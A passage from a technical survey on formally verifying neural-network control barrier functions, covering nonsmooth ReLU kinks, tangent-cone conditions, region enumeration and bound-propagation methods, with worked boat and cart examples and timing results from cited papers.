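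## What can be proved where a ReLU network has no derivative?

The kinks of a ReLU network cause no problem in discrete time, because the conditions there use only the network's values. The continuous-time conditions contain ∇V, which does not exist where a neuron switches between off and on. A trajectory can stay on one of these borders between activation regions. For example, if the cart's network contains |x2|, a cart at rest stays on the border x2 = 0, where V has no gradient.

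### A set that passes on every piece and still fails

Suppose a river carries a boat north at speed 1, and the boat can move sideways at up to speed 2:

x1' = u, x2' = 1, |u| ≤ 2.

The function V(x) = x2 + |x1| has a 0-sublevel set that narrows to a tip at (0, 0). To the right of x1 = 0, the gradient is (1, 1), so V changes at the rate u + 1, which is −1 for u = −2. To the left, the rate is −u + 1, which is −1 for u = 2. Every boundary point except the tip passes the check with a margin. But the boat leaves the set from every starting state, because it drifts north and the set ends at x2 = 0.

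At the tip, one piece requires u ≤ −1 and the other requires u ≥ 1, so no control satisfies both. A controller that follows the gradient steers toward the border from both sides, so the boat zigzags across it faster and faster. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the limit of this motion using Filippov's definition of a trajectory, in which the velocity on the border is an average of the velocities on either side. The average of (−2, 1) and (2, 1) is (0, 1), so the boat slides north along the border. V rises at rate 1 there, although it falls at rate 1 on each side.

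Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with the dynamics x1' = x1 + u and x2' = −x1 + 5x2 and unlimited control. Their candidate set is the diamond |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1. The control influences V on all four pieces, so each piece passes. But once x2 exceeds 0.2, it keeps growing under any control until the system leaves the diamond. From x2 = 0.5, the system leaves in less than 0.2 seconds.

### One control for all the gradients

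One remedy is to require a single control that works for all the pieces that meet at a point. The Clarke gradient collects the gradients of these pieces and all their weighted averages. At the boat's tip it consists of the vectors (s, 1) with s between −1 and 1. The barrier condition becomes: at every state with V(x) ≤ 0, there is one control u such that

p·f(x, u) ≤ −αV(x) for every p in the Clarke gradient at x.

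For a given u, the left side is linear in p, so it is enough to check the gradients of the pieces themselves.

To see why this suffices, suppose the system passes through x with velocity w = f(x, u), where u meets the condition. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so a short enough straight step from x in the direction w stays within one of them. That piece is one of those that meet at x, and V changes at the rate p·w, where p is the piece's gradient. This rate is at most the largest of the candidates, and therefore at most −αV. If the control jumps, the argument can fail at isolated moments, but these don't affect the conclusion because V has bounded slope. As in the smooth case, e^(αt)V therefore never rises, so V stays negative if it starts negative.

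The condition requires one control that works for every p in the Clarke gradient, which is awkward for a solver that searches for violations. A minimax theorem removes this difficulty when there is no disturbance, the dynamics are affine in u, and the control limits form a closed, bounded convex set. Such a control then exists exactly when H(x, p) ≤ −αV(x) for every p in the Clarke gradient. The solver can therefore search for a violating pair (x, p), but it has to include averages of the pieces' gradients. For the boat, H(x, (s, 1)) = 1 − 2|s|, which is −1 for the gradients of both pieces but +1 for their average (0, 1). Bounds that let the slope of an undecided ReLU lie anywhere from 0 to 1, like those of Vertovec and colleagues, cover these averages automatically.

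*Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) requires the inequality for all gradients at a kink, but Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, require it for only one. The difference doesn't matter for a fixed control law under which the velocity changes continuously, because the inequality at nearby smooth points carries over to every gradient at the kink. Requiring it for only one gradient is too weak for a law that jumps at the border. With u = −2 on the border itself, the boat's tip meets this requirement because the inequality holds for the right-hand gradient, but the boat still slides out.

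### When the corner points inwards

The Clarke condition can also reject an invariant set. If a wedge-shaped bridge pier occupies the part of the river where x2 > |x1|, and V(x) = x2 − |x1|, the right-hand piece now requires u ≥ 1 and the left-hand piece requires u ≤ −1, so again no control satisfies both at (0, 0). This time the set is invariant, because the boat can pass the pier on either side and only has to choose one at the corner.

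The exact condition therefore depends on the shape of the set. The tangent cone at a boundary point x contains the directions in which the system can move without leaving the set, to first order. Formally, z belongs to the cone if the distance from x + τz to the set, divided by τ, comes arbitrarily close to zero as τ shrinks. The general form of Nagumo's theorem requires a control at every boundary point that gives a velocity in this cone, and it needs no gradient. At the narrowing tip, the cone contains the directions that both pieces allow, while at the pier it contains those that either piece allows.

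The same distinction appears in the definition of a viscosity solution. The inequality H ≤ 0 has to hold for the gradients of smooth functions that touch V from below. At the tip, these gradients are exactly the averages in the Clarke gradient, and one of them, (0, 1), violates the inequality. At the pier's corner, V bends the other way, so no smooth function can touch it from below and the kink adds no requirement.

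Zhang and colleagues turn the tangent cone into inequalities that a program can check. At a boundary point x on a kink, some neurons have a weighted sum of exactly zero, and several activation regions meet there. The point passes if, for at least one of these regions, some control satisfies two requirements:

- The state does not leave the region. The weighted sum of a neuron at zero must not fall if the neuron is on in that region, and must not rise if it is off.
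- V does not rise according to the region's gradient.

At the pier, the region x1 ≥ 0 requires u ≥ 0 and 1 − u ≤ 0, and u = 2 satisfies both. At the tip, the same region requires u ≥ 0 and u + 1 ≤ 0, which no u satisfies. The other region fails in the same way.

(The main text of the 2023 paper calls this the Clarke tangent cone, but the definition in its proof is that of the Bouligand cone. The distinction matters at the pier, where the Clarke cone contains only the directions that both pieces allow.)

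### Listing the pieces on the boundary

To verify a network, Zhang and colleagues first find the activation regions that contain part of the surface V = 0. They divide the state space into boxes, compute bounds on V in each, and keep those where V could be zero. They then use interval arithmetic to find which neurons might switch within each remaining box. Finally, they list the possible on/off combinations and use a linear program to test whether each one occurs at a point with V = 0.

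Next, it checks the regions one by one for a boundary state at which no control works. By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them, with nonnegative weights, is a contradiction. At the boat's tip, for example, adding −u ≤ 0 and u ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −1. The solver can therefore search for the state and the weights together. This search is a linear program if the dynamics are linear and the control is unbounded and enters with constant coefficients. Otherwise it is generally a nonlinear program.

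At the last kind of point, where several regions meet, it is enough to find one control that works for all the gradients, so the Clarke condition serves as a quick first test. The full tangent-cone condition needs checking only where that test fails. In one network that Zhang and colleagues trained, four regions meet at a boundary point, but the control influences V in the same direction in all four, so a single strong enough control input works for all of them.

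The table gives some of their results. The Darboux and eight-variable systems have no control input. The drone has to steer around a tree trunk, and the spacecraft has to keep its distance from another spacecraft.

| System | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Boundary regions | Total time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 20 | 13 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 64 | 47 | 2.0 s | over 3 h |
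| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 620 s | over 3 h |
| Drone | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 185 s | over 6 h |
| Drone | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h | over 6 h |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 270 | 89 s | not applicable |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h | not applicable |
| Eight-variable system | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 s | over 3 h |

Listing the regions takes most of the time. For the drone's larger two-layer network, checking them took 18 seconds of the 3.3 hours.

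dReal rejected a drone network with 32 neurons under the policy used in training, because V rises at rate 1.30 at one state near the boundary. With no steering at all, V falls there at rate 0.01, so a suitable control exists and the network is not at fault.

The proofs have two weak points. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, point out that a nonlinear optimiser may stop at a local optimum and miss a violation elsewhere, so for nonlinear problems a pass is a proof only if the optimiser found the true optimum. The second weakness is that the program checks the safety constraint only on the surface V = 0, so it would miss an obstacle that lies entirely inside the set. Ren and colleagues prove that if the unsafe region is connected, also checking that V is positive at some unsafe state is enough to rule this out.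 The whole unsafe region must then lie outside the set, because it cannot extend inside without crossing the surface.

### Training for a simpler boundary

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces both the number of regions and the work per region. During training, it clusters the sampled states where V is close to zero and penalises differences between the neurons' on/off patterns within each cluster. To give this penalty a useful gradient, it replaces each neuron's on/off state with a steep but smooth function. The penalty acts only near the surface that the verifier has to examine, whereas Yang and colleagues' penalty simplifies the network throughout the state space.

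On a spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons, the strongest penalty cut the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, while the set still covered the same share of the safe region. With two layers of 16 neurons, the boundary had 204,175 regions under a weak penalty and 13,930 under the strongest. Without any penalty, verification timed out during training. On the drone, the strongest penalty changed coverage by between −6% and +6%.

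The verifier also follows the surface V = 0 instead of covering the state space with boxes. It starts with one safe and one unsafe state and searches the line between them for a region that contains part of the surface. It then moves to neighbouring regions by switching one neuron at a time, using a linear program to test whether the surface continues into each neighbour. For points where regions meet, it first tries simple controls, such as no control, and solves the full nonlinear problem only if those fail. The soundness theorem assumes that dReal solves the remaining nonlinear problems, which avoids problems with local optima.

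On a drone network with 128 neurons, SEEV took 21 seconds, compared with 207 for the 2023 method. On the largest spacecraft network in the comparison, the times were 60 and 299 seconds. The difference was biggest on the eight-variable system, where SEEV took 22 seconds on a network with four layers of 16 neurons and the older method had not finished after three hours. Handling the points where regions meet took measurable time only on the spacecraft networks, at most 14 seconds.

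### A fixed policy makes the corners easy

Ren and colleagues show that a verifier can skip these points if the policy is fixed and the resulting velocity f(x) is locally Lipschitz. They consider only the regions that contain a full flat face of the surface V = 0, not those that touch it only at an edge or corner. The set is invariant if and only if each of these regions has a gradient p that satisfies p·f(x) ≤ 0 at every point of its face, including the edges. This assumes that V is negative throughout the set's interior and zero exactly on its boundary, and that the set has no parts without an interior, such as isolated points.

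The boat example shows why this works. Near the tip, a policy would have to choose u ≤ −1 on the right edge and u ≥ 1 on the left edge. A continuous policy cannot jump between these values, so it fails the check on at least one edge. The same happens at the pier, where a continuous policy cannot send the boat left from one side of the corner and right from the other. The check correctly rejects the continuous policy there, even though a discontinuous policy could keep the boat in the set. The shortcut is unsound when the control can be chosen freely, because the tip would then pass the check.

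If ten regions meet at a point, the 2023 method may have to consider all 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations of them. The new condition needs at most ten checks. It also makes refutation possible, because an optimiser searches each face for a violation, and any violation it finds is real. If it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. For linear systems, a linear program alone can decide whether there is a violation.

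Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for systems with two, three, four and six state variables. They proved 17 correct and refuted 7. The 2023 method proved only five of them, all for systems with two state variables; in the other cases it gave no answer or ran out of memory. The new program was faster in all but one of the cases where both finished. For a three-variable system and a network with two layers of 32 neurons, verification took 80 seconds instead of 1,132.

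The new condition still requires listing the regions. Ren and colleagues' program took 8.6 hours on a six-variable system and a network with just two layers of 12 neurons, and it spent almost all of that time listing 7,728 regions. They did not compare it with SEEV, which may list regions much faster. SEEV verified an eight-variable network with 3,048 boundary regions in 12 seconds, whereas Ren and colleagues' program spent 1,951 seconds listing 3,052 regions in six dimensions. This is only a rough comparison because the systems, networks and computers differed.

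Ren and colleagues also object to earlier verifiers that define the derivative of a ReLU at its kink as 0 or 1. A network can compute x2 as ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), which has slope 1 everywhere. But at x2 = 0, the chain rule gives a slope of 0 if the ReLU's derivative is defined as 0 there, and 2 if it is defined as 1.

### Smooth networks and the kinks of V*

Networks with tanh or sine activations have a gradient everywhere, so the ordinary conditions apply to them, but they have no finite list of linear pieces to check. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 32 neurons using different activations. Their method verified the ReLU networks in 15 seconds on the Darboux system and 273 seconds on the drone, while dReal and Z3 could not verify the tanh or sigmoid networks within three hours. This gap reflects the solvers as much as the activations, since dReal and Z3 are both slow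 on networks of this size. Tanh gave the largest safe set on Darboux, and ReLU gave the largest on the drone. SEEV lists exact verification of networks without linear pieces as an open problem.

The true value function V* has kinks of its own, which a smooth network has to round off. For the cart moving right, V* is the larger of two smooth functions, minus 1. If a and b are these functions, a smooth substitute for their maximum is

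(a + b + √((a − b)² + 0.01)) / 2,

which is too high by at most 0.05. Its gradient is always a weighted average of the gradients of a and b. Full braking stops both functions from rising, so it also stops the rounded function, which therefore remains a valid certificate. The only cost is a slightly smaller set, without the sharp corner at (−1, 2).

Rounding the kink at the pier breaks the certificate. With the pier as the constraint, h(x) = x2 − |x1|, the boat can always steer so that h falls, so V* = h. A rounded version V has gradient (0, 1) somewhere on its boundary, where V rises under every control. Enlarging the excluded area does not help, because a smooth edge runs straight across the river at its southernmost point, and the current carries the boat over it. A smooth function whose gradient is nonzero on the boundary therefore cannot certify a set that lets the boat pass the pier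 on both sides, but a ReLU network can represent the corner exactly.

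## How are the network's derivatives bounded over a whole region?

Listing the linear pieces of a ReLU network can take hours in six dimensions, and a tanh network has no linear pieces. The alternative is to give up exactness on individual regions of states and have the solver compute an upper bound on H + αV over each one. If the bound is at most zero, the barrier condition holds throughout the region. If not, the solver splits the region and tries again on the parts. dReal already does this with intervals, but the methods below use the network's layered structure, and most of them run well on graphics processors.

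Sampling, even at many points, can't replace such a bound. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi et al., 2023) examines a published network that models how a pollutant spreads through groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points, but 21.09 among a million. The paper's certified bound, which holds for every point, is 21.34.

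### A certificate with four neurons

For the cart on the track (x1' = x2, x2' = u, |u| ≤ 1), take the network

V(x) = ReLU(x1 + 0.5x2) + ReLU(−x1 − 0.5x2) + ReLU(x2 − 0.2) + ReLU(−x2 − 0.2) − 0.8.

Its 0-sublevel set is a hexagon that keeps |x1| at or below 0.9. It is a valid certificate, and H is at most −0.2 on its boundary, even for averages of gradients at the kinks. Suppose the solver has reached the region

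−0.7 ≤ x1 ≤ −0.5, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6

and has to prove that H + V ≤ 0 there, with α = 1. In this region the second neuron is always on, and the first and fourth are always off. Only the third is undecided, because it switches at x2 = 0.2. Away from that kink, the largest value of H + V in the region is −0.6, so the claim is true with plenty of room. A crude bound can still miss it.

### Lipschitz constants

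A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. If a condition on the function's value holds at a state with margin m, it holds everywhere within distance m/L. With m = 0.1 and L = 10, one check covers all states within 0.01. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm), these states form a cube with sides of 0.02, and covering the box [−1, 1]^n takes 100^n such cubes. With six state variables, that is 10^12 checks, as many as there are points in the grid that the network was meant to replace.

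The network's weights give an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant L. ReLU and tanh never enlarge the difference between two inputs, so a layer can multiply that difference by at most the norm of its weight matrix. In the maximum norm, this is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The four-neuron network's layers have norms of 1.5 and 4, so L ≤ 1.5 × 4 = 6. The true constant is 2.5, because the four neurons are never all active at once. At the centre of the region, (−0.6, 0.3), V is −0.25. Every point in the region is within 0.3 of the centre, so L = 6 proves only that V ≤ 1.55 throughout the region.

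Training can keep L small by penalising the product of the norms, or by scaling a weight matrix down whenever its norm exceeds a limit. This helps only if the margin m doesn't shrink as well. Dividing V by ten divides both L and m by ten, so the number of points stays the same.

In discrete time, Lipschitz constants for V and for the step f_π are enough. In continuous time, the solver requires a Lipschitz constant for H, which contains ∇V. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so in general this constant doesn't exist. With a tanh network it does, because the slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most 0.77, but bounding the constant requires multiplying even more norms together.

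### Intervals through the chain rule

The same calculation that gives the gradient at one state can give bounds on it over a region. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is

∇V = Σ w_i·s_i·a_i,

where a_i holds the weights into neuron i, w_i is its weight in the output, and s_i is the slope of its activation. For a ReLU, s_i is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron is undecided, the solver knows only that s_i lies between 0 and 1.

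In the cart's region, s2 = 1, s1 and s4 are 0, and s3 is undecided. The gradient is therefore (−1, p2), where p2 = s3 − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The Hamiltonian is H = −x2 − |p2|. Since x2 and |p2| can each be as small as 0, interval arithmetic gives H ≤ 0.

For V, the second neuron outputs at most 0.7 and the third at most 0.4, so V ≤ 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.3. The sum H + V could then be as large as 0.3, so the test fails. The bound is loose partly because of the dependency problem again, since the second neuron reaches 0.7 only at x2 = 0 and the third reaches 0.4 only at x2 = 0.6.

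One cut at x2 = 0.3 is almost enough. The upper half has a bound of −0.65, because the third neuron is always on there. The bound for the lower half is exactly 0, so a program that rounds up to stay sound may need another cut.

### Lines instead of intervals

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x2 by bounding each neuron with lines instead of numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Then

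λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and it is the same line that limits the relaxed MILP. The lower line passes through the origin, and α,β-CROWN can adjust its slope to get the best final bound. If the neuron is always on or always off, both lines coincide with the function and nothing is lost.

For the third neuron, z = x2 − 0.2 lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so its output is at most (2/3)·x2. Substituting this into V gives

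V ≤ (−x1 − 0.5x2) + (2/3)x2 − 0.8 = −x1 + x2/6 − 0.8.

On the region this is at most 0, which is the true maximum of V. For the Hamiltonian, p1 = −1 gives exactly −x2, and −|p2| is at most 0, so H ≤ −x2. The sum is

H + V ≤ −x1 − (5/6)x2 − 0.8 ≤ −0.1,

which proves the condition on the whole region without a cut.

| Method | Upper bound on V | Upper bound on H + V |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, L = 6 | 1.55 | none |
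| Interval arithmetic | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Linear bounds | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| True maximum (away from the kink) | 0.0 | −0.6 |

In a deeper network, the solver works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is linear in the inputs of those neurons, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's neurons. The solver multiplies out the weights, collects the terms for each neuron in that previous layer, and repeats the process until the bound depends only on x.

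Collecting terms lets opposite effects of the same variable cancel before any rounding up, as −0.5x2 and (2/3)x2 did above. Shen and Chou (2026) explain in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that backward bounds are often much tighter because a forward pass has to choose its lines at each layer without regard to later layers.

The method needs the lower and upper bounds l and u for every neuron in advance. Li and colleagues get them by running the same backward pass from each neuron, treating that neuron as the output. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

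### Gradient bounds for ReLU networks

The bounds on a ReLU network's gradient are constants over the region, because an undecided slope is known only to lie between 0 and 1, wherever x is in the region. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses these constants to bound the product of ∇V and the velocity f, which the solver needs. If the gradient's entry p_i lies between d and D, and f_i is linear, then p_i·f_i(x) is at most D·f_i(x) where f_i(x) is positive and at most d·f_i(x) where it is negative. The combined bound is a sum of ReLUs of linear functions, which is another small network that the usual backward pass can bound. It still depends on x through the velocity, as the bound H ≤ −x2 did for the cart.

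In each region, they try only one control, a corner of the control limits. This is sound because the best control does at least as well as any particular one. After cutting a region, they choose a corner separately for each part.

In their experiments, keeping the dependence on x let the solver verify more of the surface V = 0 than an older method that uses interval arithmetic. They divided the surface into boxes and allowed both methods the same number of cuts. For a simple model of a car, the solver verified 70% of the boxes at α = 0.1, compared with 62% for the older method. At α = 1, the figures were 71% and 45%. The gap widens because a larger α gives more weight to V in the sum, and intervals ignore how V and its rate of change vary together.

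When Hu and colleagues ran both methods until every box was verified for α = 0.1, the symbolic method was faster with a small network but not always with the largest one. Interval bounds take less time per box, which can make up for the extra cuts.

### Smooth slopes and products of slopes

The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), which changes smoothly, so straight lines can bound it closely. Between z = 1 and z = 2 the slope falls from 0.42 to 0.07, so an interval containing these values is 0.35 wide. The line through the two endpoints lies above the curve, and a parallel line that touches the curve lies below it, with a vertical gap of 0.065 between them. Halving the range of z roughly halves the width of the interval, but it reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter.

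With two or more hidden layers, the gradient contains products of slopes from different layers, and a product of two linear bounds is not linear. McCormick's inequalities solve this. Suppose a lies between a₋ and a₊, and b between b₋ and b₊. Since a − a₋ and b − b₋ are both nonnegative, so is their product, and multiplying it out gives

ab ≥ a₋b + b₋a − a₋b₋.

The same argument with the upper limits gives ab ≥ a₊b + b₊a − a₊b₊. Using the lower limit of one factor and the upper limit of the other gives two upper bounds on ab. For two undecided ReLU slopes s and t, the four inequalities reduce to st ≥ 0, st ≥ s + t − 1, st ≤ s and st ≤ t.

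Vertovec and colleagues use McCormick's inequalities to bound the whole gradient. They write it as a product with one matrix per layer, each made of the layer's weights and its activation slopes. Starting from the output, they multiply in one matrix at a time and bound every product of entries. They take a weighted average of the two lower bounds on each product, and likewise of the two upper bounds. In their experiments the averaging weights are always a half, which is simple but makes the bounds looser than necessary. At s = t = 0, for example, the average of the two lower bounds is −0.5, although the product is 0. They suggest optimising the averaging weights, as α,β-CROWN does with the slopes of its lower lines.

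Tighter bounds on the slopes themselves also help. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the known shapes of functions such as tanh to tighten these bounds. They report faster checks and verification success rates of up to 100% on a pendulum, a car and a quadrotor.

### One linear test per simplex

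The product ∇V·f also depends on the dynamics f, which may contain sines and other nonlinear functions. Vertovec and colleagues replace the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion plus an interval guaranteed to contain the error. For example, the second derivative of sin(x) on [0.4, 0.6] is at most 0.565 in size, so the tangent at 0.5 is off by at most 0.5 × 0.565 × 0.1² = 0.0028. If the dynamics are themselves a neural network, ordinary linear bound propagation replaces the Taylor expansion.

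Applying McCormick's inequalities again bounds the product of the gradient and the dynamics. Adding the control term and αV gives a linear function c·x + d that is at least H + αV everywhere on the region. A linear function on a region with flat sides is largest at a corner, so the solver only has to evaluate it at the corners.

Their regions are simplices, which are shapes with n + 1 corners in n dimensions, such as triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For the cart, one triangle might have corners at (−0.7, 0), (−0.7, 0.6) and (−0.5, 0). The bound −x1 − (5/6)x2 − 0.8 is −0.1, −0.6 and −0.3 at these corners, so the triangle passes. A triangle also passes if a lower bound on V is positive throughout it, because the barrier condition applies only where V ≤ 0.

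The paper's formula for the control term needs a correction. Let v be the rate at which one control input u changes the barrier function. With |u| ≤ 1, the best control contributes |v|. The printed formula uses the lower bound on v for both limits of the control. If v lies between −1 and 0, the formula gives a contribution of 1, although the control has no effect at v = 0. The formula has to use the upper bound on v for the negative limit, which makes the test sound.

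If a simplex fails the check, the solver uses the opposite bounds to search it for a counterexample. If the upper bound on V is at most 0 at some state and the lower bound on H + αV is positive there, the true values must violate the condition. Unlike a "delta-satisfiable" answer from dReal, which can be a false alarm, such a state is always a real counterexample.

Suppose the cart could brake with only a tenth of its force. At (0.7, 0.15), V is −0.025 and H is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1, so H + V = 0.075. No neuron switches in a small triangle around this state, so the bounds there are exact and the solver finds the violation immediately.

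If neither test is conclusive, the solver cuts the simplex at the midpoint of its longest edge and tests both parts. Vertovec and colleagues chose simplices over boxes because the barrier condition usually ties several state variables together, which makes cuts along the axes less effective. The mesh is coarse where the condition holds easily and fine where V or the condition is close to zero. Their six test problems needed between 1,432 and about three million simplices.

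### Gradient nodes and boxes

α,β-CROWN reaches the same kind of bound by a more general route. It represents a function as a computation graph, in which every node is a simple operation such as an addition, a product or a ReLU. As Li and colleagues explain, the program extends this graph with further nodes that compute the gradient by the chain rule, just as automatic differentiation does in training. For the cart's network, the new nodes hold the slopes s_i, their products with the weights, and finally the two entries of ∇V. More nodes multiply these by the dynamics and add αV.

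The result is an ordinary graph with input x and output H + αV, so the usual backward pass can bound the output. Users don't have to derive anything by hand for a new system or a new type of certificate, as long as the program has linear bounds for every operation in the graph.

The program first tries to refute the claim. It starts from many random states and follows the gradient towards larger violations, moving any state that leaves the box back into it. If it finds no violation, it bounds the whole box once. If that bound fails to prove the claim, it starts cutting the box and keeps a list of the unproved pieces, which are also boxes. It takes a batch from the list, which can contain tens of thousands of boxes, bounds them all at the same time on a graphics processor, and halves those that fail.

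The simplest rule halves the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to halve the side along which the linear bound changes most, the one with the largest product of length and absolute value of the coefficient. In the cart's region, the coefficients are −1 and −5/6 and the lengths are 0.2 and 0.6, so both rules halve the x2 side.

Neither rule bases the cut's position on the neurons. Halving the cart's region at x2 = 0.3 leaves the third neuron undecided in the lower half, whereas a cut at 0.2 would settle it in both parts. Other neurons switch along slanted lines, which no axis-parallel cut can follow. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) therefore allows cuts along arbitrary hyperplanes, chosen to make more neurons linear.

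### What tighter bounds cost

Hu and colleagues describe their gradient bounds as essentially equivalent to those in earlier work on Lipschitz constants. Vertovec and colleagues apply McCormick's inequalities to the products, following Eiras and colleagues, who wanted to certify networks that are trained like DeepReach to solve differential equations in physics. Eiras and colleagues' method, ∂-CROWN, bounds the first and second derivatives with linear functions and uses McCormick's inequalities to combine them into a bound on the equation's residual. It always splits the region where the certified bound is furthest from the sampled values.

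Three methods were each given 10,000 seconds to bound the squared residual for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Interval arithmetic made five million cuts and proved that the squared residual is at most 2,780. A full backward pass through the derivative's graph made only 19,000 cuts but lowered the bound to 178. ∂-CROWN made 130,000 cuts and lowered it to 13. ∂-CROWN is faster than the full pass because it traces each layer's slopes back only to that layer's inputs, then inserts linear bounds it has already computed.

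This test shows that the best bound does not have to be the fastest to compute or the most thorough. It does not show that ∂-CROWN would beat α,β-CROWN today, because the test ran on a laptop processor, and large batches on a graphics processor change how long a cut takes. Even ∂-CROWN needed 78 hours to bring the bound down to 0.10 for a network with only two inputs, while the largest value among a million samples was 0.018.

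Solanki and colleagues need the same kind of residual bound for their error theorem. Linear bounds could in principle replace dReal there, because the maximum with zero in their equation is a ReLU.

### When cutting comes to an end

These methods are sound because every step replaces a quantity with something at least as large, but none is exact on a given region because the resulting bound can be too loose to prove a true claim. In the cart's region, the linear bound was −0.1 and the true maximum was −0.6, so the proof would have failed if the true margin had been less than 0.5. Hu and colleagues give an example in which two neurons are never both on inside a box. The derivative with respect to x1 is therefore at most √2, but bounding each slope separately would give a bound of 2√2.

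For smooth networks and dynamics, cutting removes this error because the bounds approach the true values as the regions shrink in every direction. If the condition holds everywhere with some margin, the bounds will eventually be within that margin of the true values on every region, and the proof ends after finitely many cuts. If the condition fails by some margin at a state inside the set, the bounds on a small enough region around that state will show the failure. Li and colleagues call branch and bound a complete verifier, which is true in this sense, but in practice it stops at a time limit and may return no answer. The argument also requires every side to keep shrinking. Halving the longest side ensures this, but halving the most sensitive side does not, because the solver may never cut a side whose coefficient is zero.

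The margin determines how small the regions must be. If the error on a region of width w is about w for interval bounds and about w² for linear bounds, then a margin of 0.01 requires regions of width 0.01 with interval bounds and 0.1 with linear bounds. In six dimensions, interval bounds therefore require a million times as many regions.

With no margin, the cutting never ends, because the bound stays slightly too high on every region around a boundary state where H + αV is exactly 0. The disc certificate for the cart had this problem at (1, 0).

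The true value function has the same problem along whole stretches of its boundary. Wherever V* > h, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires H = 0. For the cart, this includes the entire curved edge of the safe set, where V* is also 0, so the barrier condition holds there with equality for every α. A solver could not certify even a perfect copy of V*. A network trained to match V* will have small errors in both directions, so H will probably be slightly positive somewhere on the edge. To pass, a network needs H to be clearly negative on its boundary, as it is on the hexagon's.

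### Why the bounds cover kinks

A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, so a proof must also cover all averages of the gradients on the neighbouring pieces. Ren and colleagues criticise Hu and colleagues, among others, for setting the slope at a kink to 0 or 1.

For the hexagon, a program that tried only the slopes 0 and 1 would miss a higher value of H. On the left side of the set, at x2 = 0.2, the gradients of the two pieces are (−1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), and each gives H = −0.7. Their average is (−1, 0), on which the control has no effect, and it gives H = −0.2.

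The bounds above cover it because they hold for every slope between 0 and 1. In the cart's region, p2 could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, so H ≤ −x2 also holds for p2 = 0. The bounds also cover it in deeper networks, because at a fixed state they are linear inequalities on the gradient, and if two gradients satisfy a linear inequality, so does their average.

However, cutting the region into smaller pieces no longer closes the gap completely. An undecided slope lies between 0 and 1 however small the region is, so the solver has to prove the condition for all averages of the gradients at a kink. Where several kinks meet, it also has to prove it for combinations of slopes that never occur together. It will therefore never certify the set around the bridge pier, which is invariant even though its averaged gradients fail the test.

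The argument fails if a cut runs exactly along a kink. In the boat example, the boat is certain to leave the set given by V(x) = x2 + |x1|. If x1 = 0 lies inside a region, the gradient's first entry can be anything from −1 to 1, so the bound on H is +1 and the solver correctly does not certify the tip. But if the original box is symmetric, the first cut through x1 may run along x1 = 0. Both Li and colleagues and Vertovec and colleagues treat a ReLU as on if its input is at least 0 throughout a region, and as off if it is at most 0. The gradient is then exactly (1, 1) on the right half and (−1, 1) on the left, and H is −1 on both. Every region passes, so the solver wrongly certifies the set.

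Vertovec and colleagues used only tanh networks in their experiments, so this cannot have affected their results. It is also harmless if the policy is fixed and continuous, because Ren and colleagues' theorem then allows the solver to check each piece separately. When the control is free, the solver should count a neuron as undecided whenever its input can be exactly 0, even if only on the edge of the region. With trained weights, a kink will rarely fall exactly on a midpoint, but one would always fall on the edge of a region if the solver cut along the neurons' switching lines.

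## How large a safe set can be certified?

A network may still be useful when a solver refutes the set V ≤ 0. If all the violations lie near the edge of the set, the smaller set V ≤ −0.1 may pass without retraining. A network that passes at level 0 may also pass at a higher level, which gives a larger set, also without retraining. Finding the largest set that passes requires a search over levels, which can go wrong if it uses the wrong condition.

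### Levels of the exact function

V* cannot rise under best play, because less of the future remains at each later moment, so every set V* ≤ c is invariant. If c ≤ 0, the states in the set also meet the constraint. Lowering c further only makes the set smaller. For the cart, the set V* ≤ −0.1 has 85% of the area of the full safe set, and the set V* ≤ −0.5 has 35%.

A learned V has this property only where H ≤ 0, meaning some control can stop V from rising. Training usually leaves patches where H is slightly positive. If the edge of a sublevel set runs through such a patch, the system can be forced out of the set there.

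### A good level above bad ones

It is tempting to assume that if one level passes, all lower levels pass too. A system with one state variable and no control shows that this is false:

x' = x(1 − x²), with the constraint |x| ≤ 1.2 and V(x) = x² − 1.

The system drifts away from 0 towards 1 or −1 and settles there. V changes at the rate

V' = 2x·x(1 − x²) = −2x²V.

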